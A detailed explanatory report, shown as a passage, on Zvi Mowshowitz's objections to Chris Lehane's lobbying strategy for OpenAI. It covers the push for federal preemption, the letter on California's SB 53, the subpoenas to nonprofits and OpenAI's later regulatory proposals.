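# Zvi Mowshowitz's objections to Chris Lehane's political strategy for OpenAI

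## Who Lehane and Mowshowitz are, and what they disagree about

Chris Lehane is an American political strategist who heads global affairs at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and leads its efforts to shape AI law. He joined in 2024 after working in the Clinton White House, at Airbnb and in the cryptocurrency industry. Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer who covers AI in long, frequent posts in his newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase. Since at least January 2025, Mowshowitz has argued that Lehane is trying to free OpenAI from binding safety rules, and that OpenAI pursues this goal in bad faith, using claims it does not believe or does not care to check. A company can lobby for its own interests or misread a bill without acting in bad faith.

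### Lehane before OpenAI

Lehane made his name in the 1990s as a lawyer in the White House Counsel's Office, in a small unit that managed the scandals around President Bill Clinton. In 1995 he compiled a 332-page memo, nearly all of it press clippings, on how hostile stories about the Clintons spread through the media. The phrase "vast right-wing conspiracy," which Mowshowitz later used against him, grew out of that memo. Lehane was press secretary for Al Gore's 2000 presidential campaign, and in 2012 he co-wrote *Masters of Disaster*, a handbook on damage control whose ten commandments include "Respond with Overwhelming Force."

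Lehane explained his reasoning in a talk at Amherst College, which the journalist Issie Lapowsky quotes in *The "guerilla warrior" who taught OpenAI to fight*, a profile for the AI newsletter Transformer. He argued that anyone under attack should show the public who is behind the attack and how they stand to gain, so that critics pay "some type of price". When his interviewer suggested that this meant fighting back and making it hurt, Lehane replied, "That's exactly right."

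Airbnb hired Lehane in 2015, the year San Francisco voted on Proposition F, which would have limited short-term rentals to 75 nights a year. Airbnb spent $8.4 million against the measure, according to a Bloomberg report in Comstock's, a California business magazine, while the hotel industry mostly stayed out of the campaign. Voters rejected it, as the Associated Press reported in *San Francisco voters reject proposal to restrict Airbnb* (2015). Lehane then announced that Airbnb would help launch 100 "home-sharing clubs" across the United States. VentureBeat, in *How Airbnb bought San Francisco's vote*, described the clubs as part of a plan to protect the company before the next such fight.

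After Airbnb, Lehane became chief strategy officer at Haun Ventures, a crypto investment firm, and he sits on the board of the crypto exchange Coinbase, according to his Aspen Security Forum biography. He also helped set up Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC.

A political action committee, or PAC, raises money to influence elections. American law limits how much a donor may give to a candidate, but not how much a donor may give to a super PAC or how much a super PAC may spend. A super PAC may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. In *Cryptobros United*, Public Citizen, an advocacy group that criticizes this system, traces it to the Supreme Court's 2010 ruling in *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* and related decisions.

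In 2024 Fairshake spent about $10 million to defeat Katie Porter, a progressive Democrat, in the primary for California's open Senate seat. The group was nonpartisan, and Semafor reported in *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?* that Fairshake's committees also spent about $20 million to help two other Democrats, Ruben Gallego and Elissa Slotkin, win Senate seats in Arizona and Michigan.

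### Lehane at OpenAI

Lehane consulted for OpenAI for about a year before he took a job there. When the board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, Lehane helped engineer his return. His first title, in April 2024, was vice president of public works. In his first interview in the post, Axios' *OpenAI's Chris Lehane says AI is "critical infrastructure"* (2024), he compared building AI to the New Deal and said that "if OpenAI succeeds, by definition, [democratic] societies succeed."

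Lehane became vice president of global policy at the end of August 2024, according to Reuters' *OpenAI names political veteran Lehane as head of global policy, NYT reports* (2024). By March 2025, when Axios (2025) interviewed him again, he was chief global affairs officer, a title he still held in November 2026. He also ran OpenAI's communications for most of 2026, because the previous head had left in January and the company did not announce a successor until November (Forlini, *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications*, 2026).

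Lehane's rise coincided with a change in how OpenAI talked to governments. His predecessor, Anna Makanju, had run what Lapowsky calls a charm offensive. In May 2023 she sat behind Altman in the Senate as he proposed that the government license developers of large language models, a position he later abandoned. Axios found that by March 2025 the top AI companies had moved from asking for regulation to promoting the policies they needed to grow and to beat China.

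Lehane has consistently made a positive case of his own. He told Albergotti (2024), in *Sam Altman's political 'guru' on the US election*, that the central question for him was whether "democratic AI" would prevail over "autocratic AI". He offered the Telecommunications Act of 1996 as a model for policy, remembering it as a bipartisan decision to make the United States the center of the internet economy. He returned to the New Deal in a November 2026 memo on the next presidential election. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028*, reports that he recommended a "third path" between letting AI advance "without speed limits" and leaving control of it to "a self-appointed elite".

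### The New Yorker article

In October 2024, weeks after Lehane took over policy, the New Yorker published an article by Charles Duhigg about how Silicon Valley had learned to win elections, with Lehane at its center. In Lapowsky's summary, Duhigg portrayed him as a cunning master of the "political dark arts" who had helped Airbnb thwart housing rules and then designed the crypto industry's campaign against its political critics. Axios' *Silicon Valley's political muscles* (2024) highlighted a former Coinbase employee's remark to Duhigg that Fairshake had almost no interest in explaining crypto and targeted what politicians care about most, reelection. Lehane told Duhigg that unions and parties draw their strength from the voters they can turn out. Internet platforms have far more users than unions or parties have members.

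Other quotations were harsher. One political operative summed up the crypto lobby's message to even mild critics as "we'll end your career." Someone who had worked on a campaign with Lehane told the magazine that "the goal was intimidation." A year later, Mowshowitz reprinted that line in *OpenAI #15* from a post by one of OpenAI's critics.

One anonymous former OpenAI employee told Lapowsky that colleagues who had not known Lehane's history were stunned, and remembered thinking, "Why are we employing this guy?" Lehane made light of the article. When Albergotti asked about its attention to his hair and teeth, he said his 18-year-old had read all of it and replied, "Baldy". Asked whether he had liked it, Lehane answered "Res ipsa loquitur" (the thing speaks for itself). Albergotti did not press him on his methods, and Lehane did not dispute them.

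The article is good evidence of Lehane's reputation and of how he worked for earlier clients, but weak evidence about OpenAI, where he had barely begun to run policy. Lapowsky, who spoke to 18 people, concedes that it is often hard to know his part in a given tactic. She also quotes admirers, including a friend who denied that he was "a soulless fixer" and said he fights only for causes that match his values. OpenAI told her that his "simple north star" was to make AI's disruption benefit people. Lapowsky discloses that Transformer's publisher has taken money from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has also funded one of the groups OpenAI subpoenaed.

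### Mowshowitz and his standpoint

Mowshowitz played the card game Magic: The Gathering professionally and worked as a trader before he began writing about AI. He is a commentator who works mostly from public documents and other people's journalism, which he quotes at length and answers point by point. He makes most of his case against Lehane's strategy in five posts.

- January 2025: *On the OpenAI Economic Blueprint*, about a policy program for which Lehane wrote the introduction.
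- March 2025: *OpenAI #11*, about OpenAI's proposals for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.
- September 2025: *OpenAI #14*, about Lehane's letter on the California bill SB 53, the first reports of subpoenas to nonprofits, and a new super PAC.
- October 2025: *OpenAI #15*, about the subpoenas in detail.
- April 2026: *OpenAI #16*, about Altman's record, a further set of OpenAI policy proposals, and the company's purchase of TBPN, a technology talk show that now answers to Lehane.

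In 2024, Mowshowitz objected to OpenAI's conduct over an earlier California bill, SB 1047. He has since written that the company lobbied against it "both reasonably and unreasonably." Lehane is hard to blame for that, because OpenAI told Lapowsky that it had opposed the bill before Lehane officially took charge of policy, although he already worked there in his first role.

Mowshowitz believes that AI more capable than humans could kill everyone, and he wants rules that bind the companies trying to build it. In *OpenAI #14*, he describes himself as "relatively well-inclined towards OpenAI" compared with others who share that worry, because he thinks Meta, xAI and the major Chinese developers behave worse and only Anthropic and Google behave better. He also expects OpenAI would act far less responsibly under its president, Greg Brockman, or its chairman, Bret Taylor, than it does under Altman.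 In the same post, he says the events of that summer had forced him to lower his opinion.

In *OpenAI #16*, Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend, "certainly good and worth doing". But he says he has never seen in it a viable path to controlling superintelligent systems, and he does not believe OpenAI kept its promises in this area.

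Mowshowitz writes in the same post that he turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, to avoid both the risk and the appearance of bias, though he considered it an obviously fantastic investment. That decision removes the most obvious financial motive for attacking OpenAI, but he is not neutral and does not pretend to be. He keeps a running series on OpenAI called "The Mask Comes Off", and he wrote that the Economic Blueprint made him physically ill. Yet he agreed with a majority of its actual requests, including faster approval of power lines and government help in testing models for security risks. The dispute is therefore narrower than his tone suggests, and concerns the rules that would bind OpenAI and the means the company uses to oppose them.

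### Why the fight moved to the states

Congress has passed no general law on the safety of frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time. American states can legislate on most matters where Congress has not, and many have begun to. California matters most because OpenAI and several of its rivals are based there and no large developer can easily give up its market. A California rule can therefore become close to a national one. In September 2026, Curi (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* that OpenAI was adding policy staff as efforts to regulate AI intensified across the country, with support in both parties.

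SB 1047, the first big test, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and undergo yearly outside audits. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose violations caused or imminently threatened a catastrophe. OpenAI opposed the bill, but a group of its employees signed an open letter supporting it after the company's strategy chief told staff they were free to do so. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

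New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version required developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training to write safety plans, report serious incidents within 72 hours, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after rewriting it to resemble SB 53, the 2025 California law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Lehane, who wrote that regulating AI well was "a game of chess, not checkers," praised her for harmonizing the two states' laws.

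A company that dislikes such laws can fight them state by state, or it can ask Congress to override them all, which is called federal preemption. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject at all. The industry argues that a "patchwork" of differing state laws would burden a product sold in every state. Congress could replace the state laws with a national safety standard, or it could impose a moratorium that bans state AI laws for a period of years and puts nothing in their place.

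Mowshowitz objects to OpenAI's conduct in each of these areas. He argues that OpenAI wants the federal government to preempt state safety laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation, which would leave the company with "no enforced constraints". On SB 53, he says that Lehane used misleading arguments in his letter to Newsom to gut a modest bill, and that OpenAI used subpoenas to intimidate nonprofits that had supported the bill or opposed the company's restructuring. He also holds OpenAI partly responsible for Leading the Future, a super PAC that Lehane helped conceive and Brockman helped fund, and believes the PAC's purpose is to stop states from regulating AI at all.

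## Federal preemption: OpenAI's case and the objection to it

On March 13, 2025, Lehane sent the White House proposals for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which came out that July. In the first, on preemption, Lehane (2025) asked for a "tightly-scoped framework for voluntary partnership" between AI companies and the federal government. The Commerce Department would oversee it, perhaps by "reimagining" the US AI Safety Institute, its existing AI testing body. Companies that joined would keep the government informed about risks and new capabilities. In return they would get classified threat intelligence, an easier path to federal contracts and protection from some state laws.

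Lehane wrote that companies would take part in this plan on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". That is weaker than "light-touch" regulation, which would still be regulation. The term "light-touch" appears in neither his cover letter nor the section on preemption.

OpenAI's Economic Blueprint, *AI in America*, had already proposed the same trade in January 2025. Companies that worked with the government on testing would receive preemption from state rules on "the types of risks" that national security agencies would handle. States would keep a role in trying out AI in areas such as education and health care.

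### Lehane's argument and Mowshowitz's answers

Lehane began by citing a count from TechCrunch of 781 AI-related state bills introduced by early March 2025, and argued that this patchwork "risks bogging down innovation". The count is a weak measure of the burden because most proposed bills never become law. It also includes AI bills of every kind, while the preemption he requested concerned only state rules on "frontier model security".

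Mowshowitz did not dispute the count, and in his January post on the Blueprint he had already granted the "clear desirability of a common standard". He disagreed about what the standard should require.

Lehane also argued that state laws help China because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, so American companies bear most of the cost of compliance. In *OpenAI #11*, Mowshowitz called this "true enough" and said the advantage could be critical if the United States adopted rules like the European Union's. But he thought OpenAI had greatly exaggerated it, and he pointed out that every industry would like to claim that any requirement helps its competitors. Lehane didn't estimate what a law like SB 1047 would cost OpenAI, so readers can't tell from his argument whether the handicap would be serious or trivial.

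The claim about expertise is stronger. The federal government has classified intelligence and specialists in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons that no state can match. Mowshowitz welcomed the idea of sharing that knowledge with AI companies ("Yes! Very much so"). He objected that OpenAI wanted the tests to support the companies' own safeguards, not to determine whether releasing a model was responsible. Federal expertise is a good reason for federal testing, but not for making that testing optional or for preventing states from requiring developers to publish safety plans.

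Lehane concluded from these claims that participating companies should receive "liability protections including preemption" from state rules on frontier model security, and he named SB 1047 as an example. Mowshowitz had called the January version "a fully optional safe harbor", meaning a rule that protects a company if it takes a specified step. A company could use its cooperation with the federal government as a defense against every other requirement, then ignore the government's advice when it was inconvenient. He described this as a request for "actively less than zero Federal regulations on safety", because the federal government would impose no duties of its own and would cancel those of the states. He wrote that such an arrangement "cannot be the basis of our entire safety plan."

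OpenAI's best reply is that Lehane's cover letter calls for developers to follow "common-sense technical standards" and to be held accountable when they don't. But Mowshowitz read the proposal correctly on this point, because the section on preemption includes no such accountability. Under that section, the government would coordinate the development of standards and offer companies several incentives to take part, but no one would be required to meet the standards.

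### What Mowshowitz overstated

Elsewhere Mowshowitz overstated OpenAI's request, writing that the company wanted no requirements "on any level" from the federal government, no rules from the states, and "exemption from all liability". Lehane sought protection for companies that joined the partnership, and the state rules he singled out were those on frontier models. He did not ask to be excused from existing federal law.

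Loose drafting partly explains the misreading. Lehane described the trade as "relief from the 781 and counting" bills, which would cover far more than frontier safety, and the word "including" leaves open what other liability protections he had in mind. OpenAI did not ask for total immunity, but it asked for an undefined amount, which is worrying in a legal proposal.

Mowshowitz also said the request made no legal sense, writing "that's not how any of this works". But a footnote in the submission concedes that preempting state laws "will require an act of Congress," so Lehane knew that the White House could not grant his main request on its own. He did not say what Congress should pass, which fits Mowshowitz's other complaint, that the proposal went halfway toward something radical and then pulled back.

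Much of *OpenAI #11* is about tone. Mowshowitz accused OpenAI of "vice signaling", meaning that it presented itself as cynical and nationalistic to appeal to the administration and to investors. His best evidence comes from the section on copyright, where OpenAI warned that if American companies lost the right to train on copyrighted material, "the race for AI is effectively over." Mowshowitz called this "patently absurd" and said OpenAI knew that better than anyone. If he is right, the warning was made in bad faith, but it has no bearing on state safety laws. He identified no claim in the case for preemption that Lehane must have known to be false.

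The best defense of the submission Mowshowitz had seen came from another commentator, John Pressman. Pressman argued that the administration had asked how America could get ahead in AI and stay ahead, so it was natural for OpenAI to answer in those terms. Mowshowitz accepted the point ("And yes, there is that") but refused to excuse the rhetoric as mere strategy.

Pressman's defense explains the language about China better than it explains the request for preemption. In his cover letter, Lehane traces the proposals to the Economic Blueprint, which OpenAI published before the administration asked its question. Anthropic answered the same question with what Mowshowitz called a "least you can do" agenda with many thoughtful details, so OpenAI could have answered differently.

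### The failed attempts at a moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. Lehane had proposed preemption for companies that cooperated with the government, but the moratorium would have protected every company and required nothing in return. The Senate removed it from the bill in July by 99 votes to 1. Despite that margin, Mowshowitz wrote later that month that it "came close to actually happening".

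The Action Plan did not give Lehane the preemption he wanted either. It told federal officials to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding, while respecting states' rights to pass "prudent laws". In *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, Mowshowitz praised most of the plan and said this provision would be fine if it spared laws like New York's RAISE Act. But he was suspicious when President Trump called for "a single federal standard". He warned that people often ask for a single standard, then bar states from setting their own and make the federal one so empty that companies can do as they like.

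Supporters of preemption tried again that winter, through the annual defense bill. Leicht noted in *The Night Before Preemption* that the leading AI developers had said almost nothing in public about the effort, and that opponents would judge OpenAI by its president's donations to the super PAC campaigning for preemption. That silence makes it hard to hold Lehane directly responsible for the second attempt, but OpenAI did not publicly oppose it either.

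Congress passed the defense bill in December 2025 without preemption. The same month, Trump signed an executive order directing the Commerce Department to withhold part of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states with AI laws it considered onerous. By June 2026 the administration's push had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

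### Reverse federalism

With Congress deadlocked, Lehane turned to the states. In May 2026 he told Politico about his new plan, which he called "reverse federalism" (*Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*). OpenAI would persuade large states to pass matching laws on catastrophic AI risks, and so "de facto create a national standard" that Congress could adopt later. California and New York had already passed such laws, and Illinois was next. Lehane said these states were always going to regulate AI, and the only question was how they would do it.

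This was a real change from March 2025, when Lehane had argued that state laws would help China. It also weakened his earlier argument that state laws would create a patchwork, since three large states had written similar rules without Congress requiring it.

The change did not necessarily mean OpenAI wanted stricter rules. Lehane said he had modeled the plan on the technology industry's data privacy campaign, in which lobbyists secured near-identical state laws while Congress passed nothing. Privacy advocates widely saw those laws as giveaways to the industry, particularly because they did not let people sue over violations. Politico judged that the AI laws Lehane favored would likewise give OpenAI a stable legal framework with "relatively few regulatory teeth". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules, found that the most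 demanding state proposals had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law.

Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, concluded that the constant in OpenAI's positions was "who holds the pen". OpenAI's endorsement of Illinois's SB 315 is the best evidence against that view, because the bill required outside audits and the California and New York laws did not. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group that OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, told Politico he would have expected the company to fight for a version without audits. He still accused OpenAI of weakening the earlier laws, but thought Illinois looked like "a deliberate reset".

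### OpenAI's 2026 blueprint and a test case

On June 2, 2026, OpenAI set out what it wanted from Congress. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading for the Institute for Security and Technology, that this was one day after a White House executive order on advanced AI and the same week Altman met congressional leaders.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) is far more demanding than Lehane's 2025 submission. The law it proposes would require large developers to assess severe risks, publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and hire outside auditors every year. Before release, the most capable models would have to undergo testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute. Developers that broke the rules would face "enforceable consequences", and the law would not give them "blanket safe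 harbors" from liability. Congress would also preempt state laws on "the same frontier safety risks".

A policy agenda published the next day supports preemption "with a comprehensive federal framework in place" (OpenAI, 2026), which puts the framework first. But it is unclear whether the framework would be "in place" once Congress passed it or only once CAISI was ready to carry it out. The blueprint would delay mandatory testing until CAISI has enough staff and expertise, so if Congress preempted state laws when it passed the framework, there could be a period in which the states had lost their powers and CAISI was not yet ready to use its own.

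Suppose a federal evaluator finds that a new model would help someone make a biological weapon. The evaluator recommends holding the model back until the safeguards improve, but the developer releases it anyway.

Under Lehane's 2025 proposal, the developer would have broken no federal rule, because it had no duty to take the advice or even to have the model tested. The government might have denied it contracts, but Lehane did not propose that companies lose their legal protection for ignoring warnings. A developer that never joined the partnership would still have had to obey state law, so the public would have been least protected from one that joined and then ignored the advice.

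A state transparency law works differently. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53 requires a developer to follow its published safety framework, but not an outside evaluator's recommendation. If the framework ruled out releasing such a model, the state attorney general could seek a penalty, which the AI news site TensorFeed puts at $1 million per violation. A developer with a vague framework might owe nothing.

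Under OpenAI's 2026 blueprint, the developer would have to submit the model for testing, publish the findings and explain how it had responded. It could still release the model, because CAISI would recommend changes and "not … approve or block deployments." If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. The developer would have a separate duty to "implement appropriate safeguards", and a regulator might argue that ignoring CAISI's warning had breached it. OpenAI did not say who would decide that, or how large the penalty would be. Although no one could stop the release, the developer would face worse publicity, and perhaps greater legal consequences, than under the 2025 proposal.

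### How Mowshowitz responded

Mowshowitz replied favorably within days. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* he wrote that the document "exceeds expectations a lot" and that, with good details, it could be "the Minimum Viable Deal" for someone trying not to die. He did not object to CAISI's lack of a veto. He expected that if a test result was alarming enough, national security officials would act whether or not the law required it, and the major labs would cooperate.

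Mowshowitz argued that fines of a million dollars would not change the behavior of companies this large, and that even billion-dollar fines probably would not be enough on their own. He also worried that the federal government might enforce the law selectively or not at all. He thought Congress would start from state bills that were already compromises and would probably weaken them further. Passing any law might also persuade politicians that they had dealt with the problem.

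He thought Congress could safely preempt state rules that duplicated federal ones, such as those on audits and transparency. But if it preempted every state law on frontier risk and then never acted again, states could still pass counterproductive AI laws but not the ones that mattered. OpenAI's wording is closer to the broad version he feared, because it covers laws on the same "risks" and not just laws with the same requirements.

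Mowshowitz said he would be "fine" with the blueprint if it became the real position of OpenAI and "the PACs it supports", and if the company gave up tactics he called underhanded.

### Mandatory rules and the bills in Congress

Lehane went further on September 9, 2026, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He called for "mandatory, capability-based" national regulation, meaning rules that apply according to what a model can do, and for shared standards for when AI development should slow or stop. He wrote that states should "raise the bar" until Congress acted, and he endorsed four more California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and one on AI auditors. OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of these bills, and he attributed the change to a recent jump in AI capabilities.

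In the same statement, Lehane complained that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing the most serious risks, though his 2025 proposal would have let them do so. Mowshowitz originally objected that OpenAI wanted voluntary cooperation instead of enforced duties. This is no longer the company's stated position, but Mowshowitz's concern about preemption still applies. Lehane did not mention preemption in September, but he referred readers to the June blueprint, in which OpenAI asks for it.

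OpenAI's reasons for changing are less clear. Lehane's explanation is plausible, since AI systems had become much more capable. But his original strategy had also failed by then, and Politico described the turn to the states as a backup plan.

Support for preemption was weakening in Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would have preempted state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged that its "sweeping preemption" would make it do more harm than good.

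In July, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan as a cosponsor. It would set national standards for audits and incident reporting, which its sponsors said would avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). OpenAI endorsed the bill in September (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). But none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

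By December 4 Congress had three major proposals before it: a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". All three would let the federal government block dangerous models, and the MONITOR Act would require federal approval before any advanced model is released. By contrast, OpenAI's June blueprint would preempt state laws on frontier risks and leave the final release decision to the developer.

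## The SB 53 letter and the subpoenas to nonprofits

On August 11, 2025, while California's legislature was considering SB 53, Lehane wrote to Governor Newsom proposing that the state accept a developer's commitments to other governments in place of its own rules. He had made a similar request five months earlier, when he asked the White House for preemption. Mowshowitz called the letter to Newsom "deeply bad faith". That same month OpenAI subpoenaed nonprofits that had criticized the company, including one of the bill's sponsors, and Mowshowitz came to see the letter and the subpoenas as parts of one campaign.

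### What SB 53 required when Lehane wrote

The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the bill as it stood that August. A large developer would have to publish a safety protocol explaining how it assessed catastrophic risks and what it would do if a model reached a danger threshold. With each new model it would have to publish its risk assessments and its reasons for releasing the model. It would also have to publish assessments of models it used internally, report serious safety incidents to the state attorney general, and protect whistleblowers. From 2030 an independent auditor would check each year whether the developer was following its protocol. The attorney general could seek penalties of up to $10 million.

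The bill set no standard for how safe a model had to be. In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) called it "light-touch", because developers only had to explain "whether and how" they managed catastrophic risks. The same committee added a protection for startups, under which the bill would apply only to developers that both had used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and had more than $100 million in annual revenue.

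### What Lehane asked for

In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California to consider frontier developers "compliant with its state requirements when they sign onto a parallel regulatory framework", such as the EU's Code of Practice, or when they make a safety agreement with a federal agency. He did not mention SB 53 by name. OpenAI had announced a week earlier that it would sign the code, and it had committed to letting CAISI, the federal testing center, evaluate its models, so it could have qualified by either route almost at once. Congress would not have had to act, since California can decide what satisfies its own laws.

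Lehane's main argument was that rules should be harmonized. He said the code already imposed requirements "similar to many" that California was considering, so a separate state regime would create duplicate and inconsistent rules. He also repeated his March arguments about federal expertise and Chinese competition. In a summary of the letter, OpenAI (2025) described the choice as between "clear national standards" and a patchwork, although there was no binding national standard for California to match.

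The three routes impose considerably different duties. SB 53 would have required developers to inform the public and let California's attorney general penalize those that didn't. Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, but the EU AI Act behind it is binding law. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher whose comments Mowshowitz reprinted in *OpenAI #14*, called the code "imperfect but real regulation". He also pointed out that its transparency section mostly has developers inform regulators and customers, and only encourages them to publish. Californians would probably have learned less from a developer that followed the code than from one that followed SB 53, and their attorney general could not have enforced the code.

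A federal agreement could have required much less. Lehane said OpenAI's own commitment covered tests of "national security-related capabilities". His request did not require a qualifying agreement to include a public safety plan, incident reports or whistleblower protections, and it did not require a developer to keep its promises. Mowshowitz noted that California would treat a company as compliant for signing the code, "not even actually complying with it!" *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a long critique he cited, called the request "regulatory arbitrage", meaning an attempt to escape a strict rule by choosing a weaker one.

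### The evidence of bad faith in the letter

Mowshowitz and Brundage's most serious charge is that Lehane treated very different obligations as if they were equal. The phrase "similar to many" implies that some of California's proposed requirements had no counterpart in the code, but Lehane did not say which ones, why the state should give them up, or how a testing agreement would serve the purposes of a transparency law. Brundage thought the letter was "clearly not written by people who know what they're talking about". If so, Lehane may have been ignorant rather than dishonest. But his request depended on these frameworks being equivalent, and a company asking a governor to swap one for another should check that they are. This goes beyond ordinary advocacy and is the best evidence for the weaker form of bad faith, making claims without caring whether they are true.

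Mowshowitz also objected to what he called the false claim that California lacked the capacity to oversee these models. Lehane had claimed only that a state could not do safety testing that requires sensitive information and national security expertise. That is largely true, but SB 53 didn't require the state to test anything. Lobbyists often respond to bills with true but irrelevant statements, and this example doesn't show that Lehane was insincere.

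The passage on small developers is similar. Lehane urged California to exempt startups from rules that larger companies could better afford, although the revenue threshold had already exempted them. He did not say that SB 53 covered startups, and he asked the state to "continue" supporting them, but a reader who didn't know the bill would think it threatened startups. This was misleading, but trade groups were making the same argument more directly. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, told legislators that the bill's safety protocols would create a heavy burden for startups, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

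Mowshowitz also misdescribed SB 53 when he wrote that a developer had to spend "a full $500 million in training compute" before the law covered it. As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets no spending threshold. It defines a "large frontier developer" as one that has passed the computing threshold of 10^26 operations and whose annual gross revenue, together with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Smaller companies that pass the computing threshold have lighter duties.

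He also judged the letter against a later version of the bill. He mocked Lehane for worrying about burdens when the outside audits were "entirely gone", but they were still in the bill on August 11. FastDemocracy, a legislative tracker, lists no change to the text between July 17 and September 2. Even with both mistakes corrected, Lehane's point about startups fails, because the $100 million threshold already protected them and the audits would not have started until 2030.

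Lehane also described OpenAI as "a non-profit dedicated to building AI that benefits all of humanity". Its official mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Mowshowitz considers the difference important because the best way to fulfill the official mission might be not to build AGI. He also objected to OpenAI calling itself a nonprofit while it was trying to restructure as a for-profit company. Brundage said OpenAI's policy team had repeatedly misstated the mission, which makes a slip less likely. But the wording is also a natural paraphrase for a company that builds AI, and alone is weak evidence of intent to deceive.

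Brundage also went too far in reading the letter as containing "vague implied threats" to delay products or leave California. Lehane's only remark about companies leaving was that a "liability regime" might push out smaller developers. His comparison of AI rules to the California Environmental Quality Act, a 1970 law often blamed for the state's housing shortage, was a common kind of exaggeration.

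More broadly, Brundage suspected that OpenAI had no real interest in harmonization, since it had never set out coherent principles for federal legislation. He suggested that its real strategy was "make number of bills go down". The inference was reasonable in 2025, when the federal partnership OpenAI had proposed was voluntary.

### What happened to the bill

California did not grant Lehane's request, but legislators weakened the bill in other ways before Newsom signed it on September 29. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said in its September analysis that they had done so "to address opposition concerns".

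| Provision | Bill when Lehane wrote | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue threshold | $100 million | $500 million |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Risk assessments of internal models | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |

The law includes a limited version of what Lehane wanted. California's Office of Emergency Services may accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's only if they are at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chooses the federal route and then breaks the federal rules also violates California law. The other duties, including publishing a safety framework, still apply. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) predicted that the law would be the broadest of its kind in the United States.

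After the signing, Lehane wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI had "worked to improve SB 53" and that the final version offered a clearer path to harmonizing state and federal standards. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, one of the bill's three sponsors, wrote that he "literally laughed out loud" at this. The law did contain such a path, but Lehane left out that OpenAI had asked for a much wider one, which would have let it avoid most of the bill.

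Less than a year later, OpenAI openly supported SB 53. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 the company asked California to add rules to the law, saying it wanted to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry".

### The subpoenas

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competitor, had sued the company over its plan to become a for-profit business. Encode, which had three full-time employees, was not a party to the case but filed an amicus brief supporting some of his arguments. It had also organized an open letter questioning the restructuring.

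In early August 2025, OpenAI served subpoenas on Encode and then on Calvin personally (Krietzberg, 2025, *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*). Calvin said a sheriff's deputy delivered his as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. On August 19, a man came with a subpoena to the Oklahoma home of Tyler Johnston, founder and only employee of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*). Johnston's organization received a subpoena as well. By October, OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, according to an NBC News count cited by Futurism.

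The San Francisco Standard first reported the subpoenas in September. Mowshowitz understood from its report that OpenAI was looking only for links to Musk or to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. He already thought this was paranoid, partly because Encode had filed a federal complaint about Musk's AI company. On October 10, after Newsom had signed SB 53, Calvin revealed that OpenAI had also demanded his private communications about the bill. He had kept quiet about this demand to avoid distracting from the bill.

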